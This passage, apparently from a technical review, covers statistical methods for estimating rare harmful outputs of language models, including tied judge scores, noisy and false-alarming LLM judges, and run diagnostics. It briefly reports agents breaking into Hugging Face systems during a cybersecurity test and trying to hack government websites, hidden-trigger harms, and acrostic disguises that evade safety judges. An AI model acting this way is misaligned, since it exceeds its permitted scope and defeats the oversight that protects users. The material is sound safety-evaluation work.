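Developers often revise their definition of harm. After a Weighted Ensemble run, the evaluator can apply the new definition to the stored responses and add up the weights again. The proof above works for any event, so the new estimate is also unbiased. One run can cover many categories of harm, provided the evaluator doesn't define a category in response to what that run contained.

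Liu and colleagues tested this with another story prompt, about a rhinoceros in a forest. They set up each method for a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the same responses.

| Threshold | Reference | Weighted Ensemble | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 × 10^-5 | 4.2 × 10^-5 | 4.7 × 10^-5 |
| 4.5 | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 6.8 × 10^-5 | 5.5 × 10^-5 |
| 4 | 12.2 × 10^-5 | 12.1 × 10^-5 | 7.7 × 10^-5 |
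| 3 | 28.9 × 10^-5 | 28.5 × 10^-5 | 11.3 × 10^-5 |

The Weighted Ensemble column gives results for layer 4 followed by the score. At a threshold of 3, the Weighted Ensemble estimate is 1% below the reference, while the twisted estimate is 61% below. The twisted estimate uses guidance trained for very toxic stories, which steers the model away from the mildly toxic ones that also count at this lower threshold. A perfect twist for the old threshold would never produce those milder stories.

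Weighted Ensemble is well suited to lowering a threshold, because stories on the way to a score of 5 often pass through a score of 3. The old progress coordinate doesn't help with estimating an unrelated kind of harm. That estimate would still be unbiased, but it could be noisier than one from direct sampling, as in the third case of the earlier example.

### Copying responses and agent environments

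Both methods need a model that can continue from a given unfinished response, which anyone running an open-weight model can arrange. A commercial service works only if it accepts a partly written reply and continues it exactly as the model would have, which is impossible if part of the reply is hidden reasoning that the evaluator never receives. Commercial services also don't provide the model's internal representations. Liu and colleagues suggest instead using the score alone, or clustering the unfinished texts with a separate text-embedding model. Neither option biases the estimate, but the story test shows how much a weaker coordinate can reduce precision. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also has to read and change the next-token probabilities.

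Memory is a further constraint. A language model caches intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so 1,400 separate responses of 1,000 tokens take more than 180 gigabytes. Copies can share the cache for the text they have in common, but the software has to track which parts are shared. Wang, Yu and colleagues deal with this problem in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, using a method that resamples unfinished solutions to maths problems in parallel. The serial alternative, which makes Metropolis–Hastings changes to one response, can be very slow, and at a large budget 5% of its runs took longer than 1,318 seconds.

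An AI agent is harder to copy because its next step depends on more than text. If it has edited files, started programs and filled a database, each copy needs its own version of all of them. A virtual machine can save and restore this state. The restored copies also need fresh random numbers, since otherwise a program that resumes from the saved random state will behave identically in each copy. If everything outside the model is deterministic, the evaluator can instead repeat the agent's recorded actions from the start, which takes longer but needs no saved state.

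An evaluator can't copy the outside world this way. If an agent has emailed a stranger, two copies of the agent can't each receive an independent reply, because there is only one email and one recipient. Purchases and posts on public sites raise the same problem. The evaluator may want to study exactly these kinds of actions. Xun and colleagues cite OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and agents that tried to hack government websites while doing ordinary data retrieval.

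Splitting would make such a test more dangerous, because it copies the agents that come closest to an attack and lets each copy continue. The test therefore has to run in a closed simulation of the outside systems. The estimate then applies to the simulation, and the real rate can be very different, as it was for calculator hacking in OpenAI's deployment study.

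## Harm scores that tie, jump or reward the wrong thing

Every method described so far uses the harm score to recognise the rare event, and most also use it to decide which particles to copy. The theory requires the distribution of the scores to have no jumps, meaning that no single score may have a positive probability. The score does not have to be a smooth function of the sample, so a small change in a prompt or response may change it a lot. Walter allows practically any function g that meets the no-jump condition.

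A score function can change gradually and still produce ties. If x is a standard Gaussian input, the score max(x, 0) has no jumps, but half of all samples score exactly zero. A score that equals x below 1 and x + 5 from 1 upwards jumps at 1 but produces no ties, so under the ideal conditions its number of moves still has a Poisson distribution.

The transition kernel works better when the score is smooth. If similar samples have similar scores, a changed copy of a high-scoring particle will usually score high too, and a gradient can show which changes raise the score. If the score were a hash of the prompt's text, there would be almost no ties, but starting from a high-scoring prompt would be no better than starting from any other. The error formula for quantiles divides by f(q), the density of scores at q, so that density must be positive.

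### How ties distort the number of moves

Ties are common because many judges give whole-number grades. For example, if grades run from 0 to 5 and one in ten of the responses that reach a grade also reaches the next, the probability of the harmful event, grade 5, is p = 0.1^5 = 10^-5. The formula (1 − 1/N)^M gives this value only if each particle moves ln(1/p) = 11.5 times on average.

The procedure described earlier accepts a replacement only if it scores strictly above the current level. A particle that has reached at least grade d is at exactly d with probability 0.9 and higher with probability 0.1. It therefore stops at each of the five grades below the target with probability 0.9 and makes one move from each grade where it stops, for an average of 4.5 moves. This gives an estimate of about e^(−4.5) = 0.011, which is 1,100 times too high. With 1,400 particles, repeated runs would agree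 to within about 2%, so repetition doesn't reveal the error.

Allowing replacements with equal scores causes the opposite error. Each new draw has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the current grade. The particle makes k moves at that grade with probability 0.9^k × 0.1, so it averages 0.9/0.1 = 9 moves there. It averages 45 moves over five grades, and the estimate is about e^(−45), or 3 × 10^(−20).

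In general, among samples that score at or above a grade, let Δ be the share that score strictly above it. That grade should contribute ln(1/Δ) moves per particle, but the strict rule gives 1 − Δ and the rule that allows equal scores gives 1/Δ − 1. These values are 2.30, 0.9 and 9 when Δ = 0.1, and they nearly coincide when Δ is close to 1. If only 1% of the remaining samples share a score, either rule changes the estimate by about 0.005%. Ties are therefore usually harmless in a score such as response length, where each value is rare, although Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias their estimates.

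### Corrected estimators and tie-breaking

Walter derived unbiased estimates for both rules. They require the evaluator to save every level and count how often each score appears in the merged list. If a score appears r times, its factor in the estimate is

- 1 − r/N under the strict rule, and
- (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r) if equal scores are allowed.

The estimate is the product of these factors. With 1,400 particles, the strict rule produces about 1,260 moves at each grade, so each factor is 1 − 1,260/1,400 = 0.1. The other rule produces about 12,600 moves at each grade, and each factor is again 0.1. A score that appears once has the factor 1 − 1/N under either rule, so the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance whether ties will occur.

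The factor 1 − r/N is the observed share of particles above the tied score. Methods that keep a fixed fraction also need to use the observed share. For example, an evaluator may want to keep the top tenth when 5% of particles score above the cutoff and 30% score exactly at it. If the evaluator keeps all 35% but still multiplies by 0.1, the estimate is 3.5 times too low. Multiplying by 0.35 corrects it.

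The third remedy removes the ties by giving each particle a random number u between 0 and 1. The evaluator ranks particles first by grade and then by u. A particle with grade 2 and u = 0.9 ranks above one with grade 2 and u = 0.4, but below any particle with grade 3. This ranking is continuous, so the Poisson distribution, the usual formula and its confidence interval apply again.

The number u has to stay with its particle. A copy gets the same u, and the kernel may redraw it only if the new pair still ranks above the current level. If the evaluator drew new numbers for every comparison, particles could fall back below levels they had already passed.

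The table compares the three approaches for 1,400 particles, assuming ideal new particles. The last column leaves out the initial samples.

| Rule for replacements | Moves per particle | Uncorrected estimate | CV after correction | Relative calls for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly higher score | 4.5 | 0.011 | 18% | 1.53 |
| Equal or higher score | 45 | 3 × 10^-20 | 5.7% | 1.53 |
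| Higher grade, or same grade and higher u | 11.5 | 10^-5 (already correct) | 9.1% | 1 |

Walter's own version of tie-breaking takes more calls than the table shows. It uses the rule that allows equal scores but counts a draw at the same grade only if its u is higher, so it needs 45 draws per particle to get 11.5 counted moves. The advantage is that one run provides both the corrected estimate and the one with a known distribution.

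The strict rule also works poorly in small runs, because it can only copy particles already above the tied grade. If each of 100 processors has 14 particles, about 23% of the processors (0.9^14) start with every particle at grade 0 and have nothing to copy. Walter warns that the strict estimate can be zero when 1/Δ is comparable to the number of particles.

Walter tested the estimators on a logic puzzle with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions. The score was the number of conditions that a random assignment satisfied, and the probability of satisfying all of them was 6 × 10^-20. With 1,000 particles and equal scores allowed, the corrected estimate had a relative error of about 18%. An earlier method replaced the integer score with a continuous one designed for this puzzle. Its error was 33% for a similar number of samples, although its theoretical error was 12%. The continuous score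 made it harder for the kernel to produce independent particles.

Tie-breaking corrects the count but doesn't help particles reach higher harm scores, because u contains no information about harm. A finer score can do both. One such score is the average of the grades a language-model judge could give, weighted by the probability the judge computes for each. This average distinguishes many responses that would otherwise tie.

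### Harms that depend on a trigger

Splitting saves computation only if particles with higher scores are more likely to lead to the event. Imagine a model that behaves normally unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. Without the phrase, the score reflects only how rude the reply is. Selecting prompts that get ruder replies doesn't make the phrase more likely to appear, so the kernel has to produce it by chance.

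If every kernel step has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the phrase, the 388,000 calls of the running example produce it 0.39 times on average. About 68% of runs never produce it, the same share as with direct sampling on the same budget. If no harmless reply can reach the threshold, these runs get stuck at the highest harmless score, and the evaluator has to stop them and report zero.

If the score detects only some of the conditions for harm, splitting helps only with the rarity of those conditions. Suppose that harm requires both a dangerous question and a trigger. One prompt in 100 contains the question, which the score detects, and one in 10,000 contains the trigger, which the score doesn't detect. The probability of harm is again 10^-6. Splitting easily reaches the level that 1% of samples exceed, but must then estimate the remaining factor of 10^-4 in a single step. Among 1,400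 particles at that level, the expected number with the trigger is 0.14, so 87% of runs return zero and the rest return 7 × 10^-6 or more.

The average over many runs is correct, but reducing the error to 10% requires a million particles at the last level. At 20 calls per particle, that is 20 million calls, only five times fewer than direct sampling needs. Adding levels below the jump does not reduce the error, because it comes from the last factor.

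If the developer knows the trigger, splitting is unnecessary. A text search through a billion logged prompts would find about 1,000 that contain a one-in-a-million phrase, enough to estimate the phrase's frequency to within about 3%. The developer can then test the model on those prompts to measure how often the phrase causes harm, and multiply that by the phrase's frequency to get the harm rate. If the trigger is unknown, the evaluator needs a signal that changes before the harm appears, such as a progress coordinate based on internal activations, but such a signal may not exist.

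### Scores that favour the wrong route

A score can also rise steadily and still draw particles away from most of the harm. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) constructs several such cases. In one, there are two independent standard Gaussian inputs, and failure occurs if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The total failure probability is 3.2 × 10^-5, and the first input accounts for 99% of it. But the score rises slowly with the first input until 3.5 and steeply after that, while it rises steeply with the second input until 2 and slowly after that.

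The two inputs account for roughly equal numbers of particles above the level that 10% of samples exceed. Above the level that 1% exceed, the second input accounts for about 99 particles in 100. Breitung used 500 particles. Of 500 independent particles above the 10% level, on average only 0.5 have a first input large enough to pass the 1% level. About six runs in ten would therefore have no particles left that passed because of the first input, and would end with an estimate near 2.9 × 10^-7, which is 110 times too low. Using the larger of (first input − 4) and (second input − 5) as the score would define exactly the same failures without this problem.

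A judge could have the same defect if it gives high scores to hostile wording but raises the score for dangerous instructions only when they are nearly complete. Splitting would then replace the early stages of dangerous replies with hostile ones. The evaluator can avoid this by running splitting separately for each kind of harm, with a score designed for that kind.

In another of Breitung's examples, the score is the absolute value of the product of the two inputs, and there are four equally likely failure regions. Of 50 runs, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Contrary to Breitung's argument, missing regions shouldn't lead to underestimates in this symmetrical case, because a particle has the same chance of reaching the threshold in every region. But reviewers who read the final particles to learn what kinds of harm a model can cause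 would have missed at least one region in 41 of the 50 runs.

### Random responses and random judges

The theory assumes that each sample has one fixed score. But if the model samples its responses, or the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, the same prompt can score 2 on one attempt and 5 on the next. The solution is to include the random numbers ω behind the response and verdict in the particle, along with the prompt x, so that the score g(x, ω) is fixed. In practice, the evaluator stores each response and its score with the prompt. A kernel step may change the prompt, redraw the random numbers, or both. If the new score is not above the level, the particle keeps its old prompt, response and score.

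The run then estimates the probability that a random prompt, with a random response and a random verdict, scores above q. If the judge is accurate, this is the average harm rate in use, not the share of prompts that are dangerous. A prompt that elicits harm 1% of the time can stay in the population after one high-scoring response, even though most of its later responses would be harmless. An evaluator who wants the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above 1% needs to score each prompt on hundreds of responses, which multiplies the number of calls by the same factor.

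As with the tie-breaking number u, the evaluator must not redraw the random numbers behind a stored score before each comparison. Keeping the old score is valid but can slow the kernel down. If a prompt elicits harm 1% of the time, 99% of attempts to redraw its response fail at the final level. If every step redraws the whole response and the prompt changes don't make harm more likely, 82% of copies remain unchanged after 20 steps. Redrawing only the end of the response will probably succeed more often.

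Randomness in the judge also inflates the estimate. Suppose the true harm score is standard normal and the threshold is 4.75, so that p = 10^-6. If the judge adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that the judged score exceeds the threshold is 1.1 × 10^-5. Most of the final particles exceed the threshold only because the noise raised their scores. If the judge scored them again, their average score would be about 4.0, and only about one in seven would exceed the threshold a second time.

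Averaging four independent verdicts per response halves the noise and reduces the measured probability to 2.0 × 10^-6. A judge with deterministic decoding doesn't have this noise, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

### False alarms

A judge might catch every harmful response but also flag one harmless response in 10,000. If the true harm rate is 10^-6, the flagged rate is 1.01 × 10^-4, and 99% of flagged responses are harmless. A splitting run can estimate the flagged rate accurately, but that rate is about 100 times the true harm rate.

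Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels daily samples of posts. If s is the share of harms that the judge catches and f the share of harmless cases that it flags, then

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

The second term dominates when harms are rare, so Dobi and colleagues write their labelling prompts to minimise false positives, as long as the labeller still catches enough violations.

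Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

p = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f),

which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges. It works well for common outcomes, but not here. To find a harm rate of 10^-6 to within 10%, the evaluator would have to know f to within 10^-7. When f is 10^-4, that takes about ten billion harmless responses with human labels.

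*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the tolerable rate instead of the estimate. If a developer tolerates a harm rate of α, the highest acceptable flagged rate is f + (s − f)α, where f is the false positive rate and s is the true positive rate. With f = 10^-4, s = 0.9 and α = 10^-6, this is 1.009 × 10^-4, while a model that causes no harm has a flagged rate of 1.000 × 10^-4. Splitting with 1,400 particles has an error of about 8% at this rate, so it can't detect the 0.9% difference between the two.

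A common measure of judge quality doesn't reveal the problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking J = s + (1 − f) − 1, because the correction becomes unstable when J is small. The judge in this example has a J of 0.90, which is excellent for ordinary accuracy tests but far too low for a harm rate of 10^-6.

### Measured judge errors

Published false-positive rates are much higher than 10^-4. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions. The judges wrongly flagged 3% to 90% of harmless conversations; GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. In *SARSteer* (2025), human annotators checked a judge's labels for 500 responses. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses (14%) and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). It tended to react to a sensitive topic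 even when the response was safe.

These test sets contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, so the rates don't carry over directly. But tests of this size can't establish a rate as low as 10^-4. By the rule of three, that would take 30,000 harmless responses without a false alarm.

The direction of the errors also depends on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. When Fanar's instructions contained no examples, it missed violations 14 to 20 times as often. ChatGPT mostly erred by flagging acceptable responses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, compared seven safety judges on Chinese responses and found that none had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-positive rate.

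A judge's accuracy can also change with the model it evaluates. When Fiedler used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying the judge's error rates measured on one model to another can reverse a comparison between the two. A developer who compares two versions of a model therefore needs human labels for both.

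When the same judge produces two measurements, their agreement doesn't show that the judge is accurate. Williams and colleagues used the same graders to forecast misbehaviour rates and to measure them after release. They say they validated the graders, but also that the graders may be imperfect. An error that affects both rates equally would not show up as a forecasting error.

### Human labels on the final particles

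A better correction for rare harms starts from the flagged responses. If v is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, then

rate of harms that the judge catches = flagged rate × v.

The final particles of a splitting run are a sample of flagged responses, so reviewers can estimate v by labelling them, without needing s or f. In the example above, a run with 1,400 particles takes about 259,000 calls to reach the flagged event, while direct sampling would need about 14 million calls to collect 1,400 flagged responses.

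With v = 1%, reviewers would find about 14 harmful responses among the 1,400. The estimate of v would then have an error of 27%, and the estimate of the harm rate would have an error of 28%, which includes the error of the splitting run. Reducing the labelling error to 10% takes 9,900 labels. The evaluator can generate the additional particles to label by running more kernel steps above the threshold. If reviewers find no harmful response among 1,400, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.2 × 10^-7 on the rate of harms that the judge catches.

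These figures assume independent particles, and labels on close copies provide much less information. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation cases from the same random sample as the main estimate, because convenient test cases can misstate the error rates. For splitting, this means selecting particles for review at random rather than by how alarming they look.

Reviewers also have to apply the definition of harm that the evaluator wants to measure. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges of document-based answers, reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine. In 22 cases the answer contained an error other than the one the test had planted, in two the reference label was wrong, and one case was unclear. Dobi and colleagues likewise report that most false positives are posts that come close to breaking the rules, and few are harmless. A separate label for borderline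 cases lets the evaluator calculate the harm rate under both a strict and a loose definition.

If the false alarms share a pattern, the developer can correct the judge. The corrected judge defines a new score, so the developer needs a new run to estimate its flagged rate.

### Missed harms

Labelling the final particles can't reveal harms that the judge scores below the threshold, because the run has already discarded them. The full harm rate is the rate of caught harms divided by s, the fraction of harmful responses that the judge catches. Estimating s requires a representative sample of harmful responses, including those the judge misses, and obtaining one is as hard as the original problem.

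*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction factor can recover the true defect rate from a flagged rate of zero. In a later set of 220 conversations, the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but its pass-or-fail result didn't depend on these notes. Splitting on the pass-or-fail result would also have found no defects, however many particles it used.

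Human labels at lower levels are a weak check. If reviewers find no harm among 1,400 independent particles above the level that 1% of samples exceed, harms above that level could still occur in up to 2.1 × 10^-5 of all samples. If they find no harm among 1,400 samples from the other 99%, the harm rate there could still be as high as 0.2%. Lowering that bound to 10^-6 would amount to direct sampling with human judges.

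A second judge can reveal some missed harms if it makes different mistakes. But when Yang and colleagues disguised harmful requests as acrostics, in which characters at fixed positions spell out a hidden message, all seven judges became worse at recognising unsafe responses.

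## Checking a run and stating an upper bound

The confidence interval of a splitting run depends only on the number of moves, so a run whose kernel failed can have just as narrow an interval as one whose kernel worked. The evaluator, or an auditor with access to the records, has to check the kernel separately, starting with thresholds where direct sampling can still measure the right answer.

### Agreement with direct sampling

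A run that reaches p = 10^-6 also estimates the probability of exceeding every lower threshold. If one sample in 1,000 exceeds a threshold, about 100 of 100,000 direct samples will exceed it, which gives an estimate with a 10% error. The splitting estimate at the same threshold has a 7% error with 1,400 particles. Under ideal conditions, the two estimates differ by less than about 24% in 95% of cases. The direct samples increase the compute for the run by about a quarter.

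A clear mismatch at 10^-1 or 10^-2 usually means a simple mistake, such as tied scores, a wrong acceptance rule or a system prompt that differs between the two programs. A gap that grows with the threshold suggests that the kernel mixes poorly. Agreement at 10^-3 doesn't rule out a gap at smaller probabilities. If the run overestimates every tenfold step by 5%, the error is 16% at 10^-3, which this comparison would probably miss, and 34% at 10^-6.

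Even in engineering, the comparison rarely extends to the rarest events. Walter used 10 million direct samples to get a reference failure probability of 4.3 × 10^-5 for the vibrating mechanical system described earlier. For the version with a failure probability near 4 × 10^-7, the reference value came from subset simulation, which could fail in the same way as the method under test.

### Stability with a longer burn-in

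The next check is to repeat the run with T = 40 instead of 20. Two independent estimates with errors of 10% should agree to within a factor of about 1.3. A larger change, or a steady drift over successive doublings of T, such as from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.1 × 10^-6, means the burn-in was too short.

One doubling may not be enough, because both runs can be far from the right answer. Nested sampling also replaces the lowest particle at each iteration, and *Comparison of Step Samplers for Nested Sampling* (2022) calibrates several kernels for it by raising the number of steps until a test no longer detects bias. On a problem with 100 inputs, one kernel had not converged even with more than 1,024 steps. *Nested sampling for physical scientists* (2022), a review, states that the number of steps a random walk needs grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the 200 Gaussian numbers behind each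 prompt in RareTrap, that suggests tens of thousands of steps, although far fewer may be enough if the score depends on only a few directions.

### Acceptance rates and ranks

The evaluator should record the acceptance rate separately for each range of levels, because an average over the whole run can hide a kernel that stops working near the threshold. If each step has the same chance of acceptance, the share of copies still unchanged after 20 steps is less than 0.1% at an acceptance rate of 30%, 12% at a rate of 10%, and 82% at a rate of 1%. A rate near 100% is also suspicious, because the steps may be tiny or the kernel may be accepting changes that leave the text of the prompt the same. The record should therefore include how many tokens changed.

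On its own, an acceptance rate close to its target is weak evidence that a run's estimate is accurate. Parulekar and Liu's rates were close to their target even in runs whose estimates were 1,000 times too low.

Fowlie, Handley and Su (2020), in *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics*, propose a test based on how each new particle's score ranks among the others. Under ideal conditions, a new particle is equally likely to land in any position when the evaluator ranks it. With 14 particles per run, each of the 14 positions should occur about 1,380 times in 19,340 moves, with a standard deviation of 36. Too many high positions mean that particles climb too fast, which makes the estimate of p too high. The test also detects ties, because tied particles share a position. Fowlie and colleagues apply it to successive blocks of N moves as well as to the whole run, since a failure in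 one range of scores can otherwise be hidden by thousands of good moves.

An auditor can do this test long after the run if the evaluator saved the scores. *An Order Statistics Post-Mortem on LIGO-Virgo GWTC-2 Events Analysed with Nested Sampling* (2022) applies it to analyses of gravitational-wave events.

However, the test can miss a serious bias. Fowlie and colleagues ran nested sampling 100 times on a Gaussian problem with 50 inputs, using half the recommended number of steps. The typical estimate was 12 times too low, but the ranks looked uniform and the spread between runs was close to the error that the program reported. The bias disappeared with the recommended number of steps, so doubling the burn-in would have exposed it.

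One weakness of the rank test is that a kernel can pass it without moving the copies at all. An unmoved copy lands next to a randomly chosen particle, so in a large population its position is almost perfectly uniform.

### Surviving families

Every particle at the end of a run descends, through a chain of copies, from one of the particles at the start. The evaluator can count how many of the original particles still have descendants. To calculate the number to expect under ideal conditions, follow the family lines backwards from the end. When A lines remain, each earlier move merges two of them with a probability of about (A/N)², so 1/A grows by about 1/N² per move. After N ln(1/p) moves,

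A ≈ N/(1 + ln(1/p)).

For a single population of 1,400 and p = 10^-6, that is about 95 families. A count of ten would mean a few families had an inherited advantage that the kernel did not erase. Even 95 families can be too few if the kernel never changes an important feature. If it can't change a prompt's language, for example, the 1,400 final particles contain only about 95 independent draws of the language.

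The count says little about very small runs. With 14 particles, a run ends with an average of 1.3 families even when everything works.

We can also use family lines to estimate the error without assuming a perfect kernel. *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) proves that a formula based on pairs of final particles from different families remains valid for large populations when the levels are chosen adaptively during the run. If only one family survives, there are no such pairs, and the formula gives a relative error of 100% whatever the true error is.

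### Planted events

The last check is to run the program on a rare event whose probability the evaluator knows. *A statistical test for Nested Sampling algorithms* (Buchner, 2014) used a problem with a known answer to test how fast the levels rise, and some existing algorithms failed. Such problems test the program, but they may be much easier than estimating extreme quantiles of the real harm score.

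The evaluator can test the kernel on the real prompts by planting an event of known probability. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 in the reference distribution is in Welsh. The evaluator replaces the judge's score for these prompts only with −2 ln u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 stored with the particle. This score exceeds 13.82 when u is below 0.001, so the planted event has probability 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. If the estimate was 10^-6 before, it should now be close to 2 × 10^-6, and about half of the final particles should be in Welsh.

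A kernel that can't translate prompts will fail this test. A single population of 1,400 starts with 1.4 Welsh prompts on average, and 25% of such populations start with none and miss the planted event. The others give estimates that depend mostly on how many Welsh prompts they started with. The evaluator should plant several events of different kinds, but planted events can only represent routes that somebody has thought of.

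Xun and colleagues have published a test set for methods that split unfinished responses. Its billion labelled responses give the probabilities of 108 prompt-behaviour pairs, each with a standard error below 5%.

### The spread between runs

The 100 independent runs of the running example allow a further test without any new runs. The number of moves per run should average about 193, with a standard deviation of about 13.9. With 100 runs, the observed standard deviation should fall between 12.0 and 15.8 in 95% of cases.

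A standard deviation of 28 means the variance is four times what the theory predicts. The total number of moves over the 100 runs then has a standard deviation of 28 × √100 = 280, and dividing by N gives an error of 20% for the estimate of p, twice the ideal figure. Widening the interval to match may not be enough, because pooling the moves can also bias the estimate when the runs differ this much. If the counts are roughly normal, the average of the 100 separate estimates would be about 5 × 10^-6, compared with a pooled estimate of 10^-6. A gap this large usually means some runs found an easier route to the event.

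A spread that is too small is also a bad sign. With the previous section's whole-number grades, the variance is a tenth of the Poisson variance if the rule accepts only strictly higher scores, and ten times the Poisson variance if it also accepts equal scores.

Passing the test doesn't rule out a route that every run missed. Suppose the missing route accounts for 90% of the harm. Without it, every run behaves as it would for an event with a probability of 10^-7. The runs make 226 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 15.0, as the theory predicts for that mean. The counts don't show that the mean should have been 193. In the earlier example with encoded prompts, every run misses the route in 25% of evaluations.

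The individual counts are also worth plotting. If one run in that example finds the encoded prompts, it makes about 135 moves, while the other 99 make about 226 each. That run may be the most informative one, but it barely changes the standard deviation.

*Nested sampling for physical scientists* states that a population of n particles reliably finds only routes that contain more than about 1/n of the samples above the current level. With 14 particles per run, that threshold is about 7%. The paper concludes that we generally can't be certain a run found every route.

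### Samplers that produce examples of a behaviour

Evaluators often want examples of a rare harm as well as its probability. PosteriorBench, the November 2026 benchmark from Xun and colleagues, tests ways to build a sampler that produces such examples, such as fine-tuning a model or writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour. At least 10% of a sampler's responses must show the behaviour. The benchmark then compares these responses with true examples that direct sampling found.

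It measures coverage and realism. Coverage is the average, over true examples, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the sampler's probability. Realism is the average, over the sampler's own examples, of the logarithm of the sampler's probability divided by the true probability. Both are zero for a perfect sampler. A coverage score of 3 means that the sampler typically gives a true example about 20 (e^3) times too little probability.

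No method produced faithful results with few model calls. In one task, the model had to use a profane word while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". Fine-tuning scored 3.1 for coverage and 4.3 for realism (lower is better) but took 3.7 million model calls. The best automatically chosen system prompt took only 19,000 calls but scored about 25 on both. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scored 50.0 and 47.3, and its example output was mostly gibberish containing a swear word. Every method did worse on two harder behaviours that needed a language-model judge.

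The researchers also used the samplers to estimate the probability of each behaviour, weighting 960 responses to correct for the changed distribution. Without further adjustment, fine-tuning at the largest budget was the most accurate method, but its estimates were off by a factor of about four on average. Estimates from system prompts were off by a factor of 20 to 90. The number of responses needed for an accurate estimate is roughly e^(coverage score) divided by the share that show the behaviour. When a sampler needed more than 960 responses, its estimate was usually too low.

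The benchmark's results are a reason not to treat a collection of harmful examples as representative, although the benchmark doesn't test splitting guided by a harm score. They also show that a poor sampler tends to give estimates that are too low, which is dangerous when setting an upper limit on a harm rate.

### The upper limit from splitting and from direct sampling

For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval usually matters most. The one-sided 95% limit from splitting is

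p̂ × exp(1.645 × √(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

For an estimate of 10^-6 with 1,400 particles, the upper limit is 1.18 × 10^-6. If the evaluator uses the same 388,000 calls for direct sampling and sees no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.7 × 10^-6. The direct limit is 6.6 times as high, but it requires only independent samples from the reference distribution and no assumption about kernels.

The table shows how the gap changes with p. Both methods use the number of calls that splitting needs with 1,400 particles and T = 20. The table assumes that the splitting estimate equals p and that direct sampling finds the expected number of harms, rounded to a whole number.

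| Exceedance probability p | Calls | Harms found by direct sampling | Direct limit | Splitting limit | Direct ÷ splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 195,000 | 195 | 1.13 × 10^-3 | 1.12 × 10^-3 | 1.0 |
| 10^-4 | 259,000 | 26 | 1.39 × 10^-4 | 1.14 × 10^-4 | 1.2 |
| 10^-5 | 324,000 | 3 | 2.4 × 10^-5 | 1.16 × 10^-5 | 2.1 |
| 10^-6 | 388,000 | 0 | 7.7 × 10^-6 | 1.18 × 10^-6 | 6.6 |
| 10^-7 | 453,000 | 0 | 6.6 × 10^-6 | 1.19 × 10^-7 | 55 |
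| 10^-9 | 582,000 | 0 | 5.2 × 10^-6 | 1.22 × 10^-9 | 4,200 |

When direct sampling finds no harm, its upper limit depends only on the number of calls. The upper limit from splitting keeps falling as p falls, so the evaluator relies more on the kernel. At 10^-6, an undetected error of a factor of seven would cancel splitting's whole advantage over direct sampling, and the lost route in the encoded-prompt example causes an error of a factor of ten.

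An evaluator with twice the budget should therefore run both splitting and direct sampling. If the true rate were ten times the splitting estimate of 10^-6, a separate set of 388,000 direct samples would contain at least one harm 98% of the time. This safeguard doesn't work for much rarer events. If splitting gave an estimate of 10^-9 and the true rate were 10^-6, the same number of direct samples would contain no harm 68% of the time.

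Both limits apply to the rate at which the judge flags samples, which the evaluator still has to correct for the judge's errors.

### Exact binomial limits

The rule of three is the simplest case of a limit that works for any number of harms. If k of m independent samples are harmful, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer harms would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

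where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of m. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a normal approximation, so the limit is at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time, however small p is. For rare harms, the limit is about 4.7/m after one harm, 6.3/m after two and 17/m after ten.

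A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, which raises the upper limit for zero observed harms to 3.7/m. For 388,000 samples, that is 9.5 × 10^-6, compared with a one-sided limit of 7.7 × 10^-6, so a report has to state which kind it uses. The evaluator also has to choose m in advance, because the limit no longer has 95% confidence if sampling continues until it looks low enough. The formula doesn't apply to the particles of a splitting run, because they are not independent samples from the reference distribution.

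### Bounds that hold with certainty

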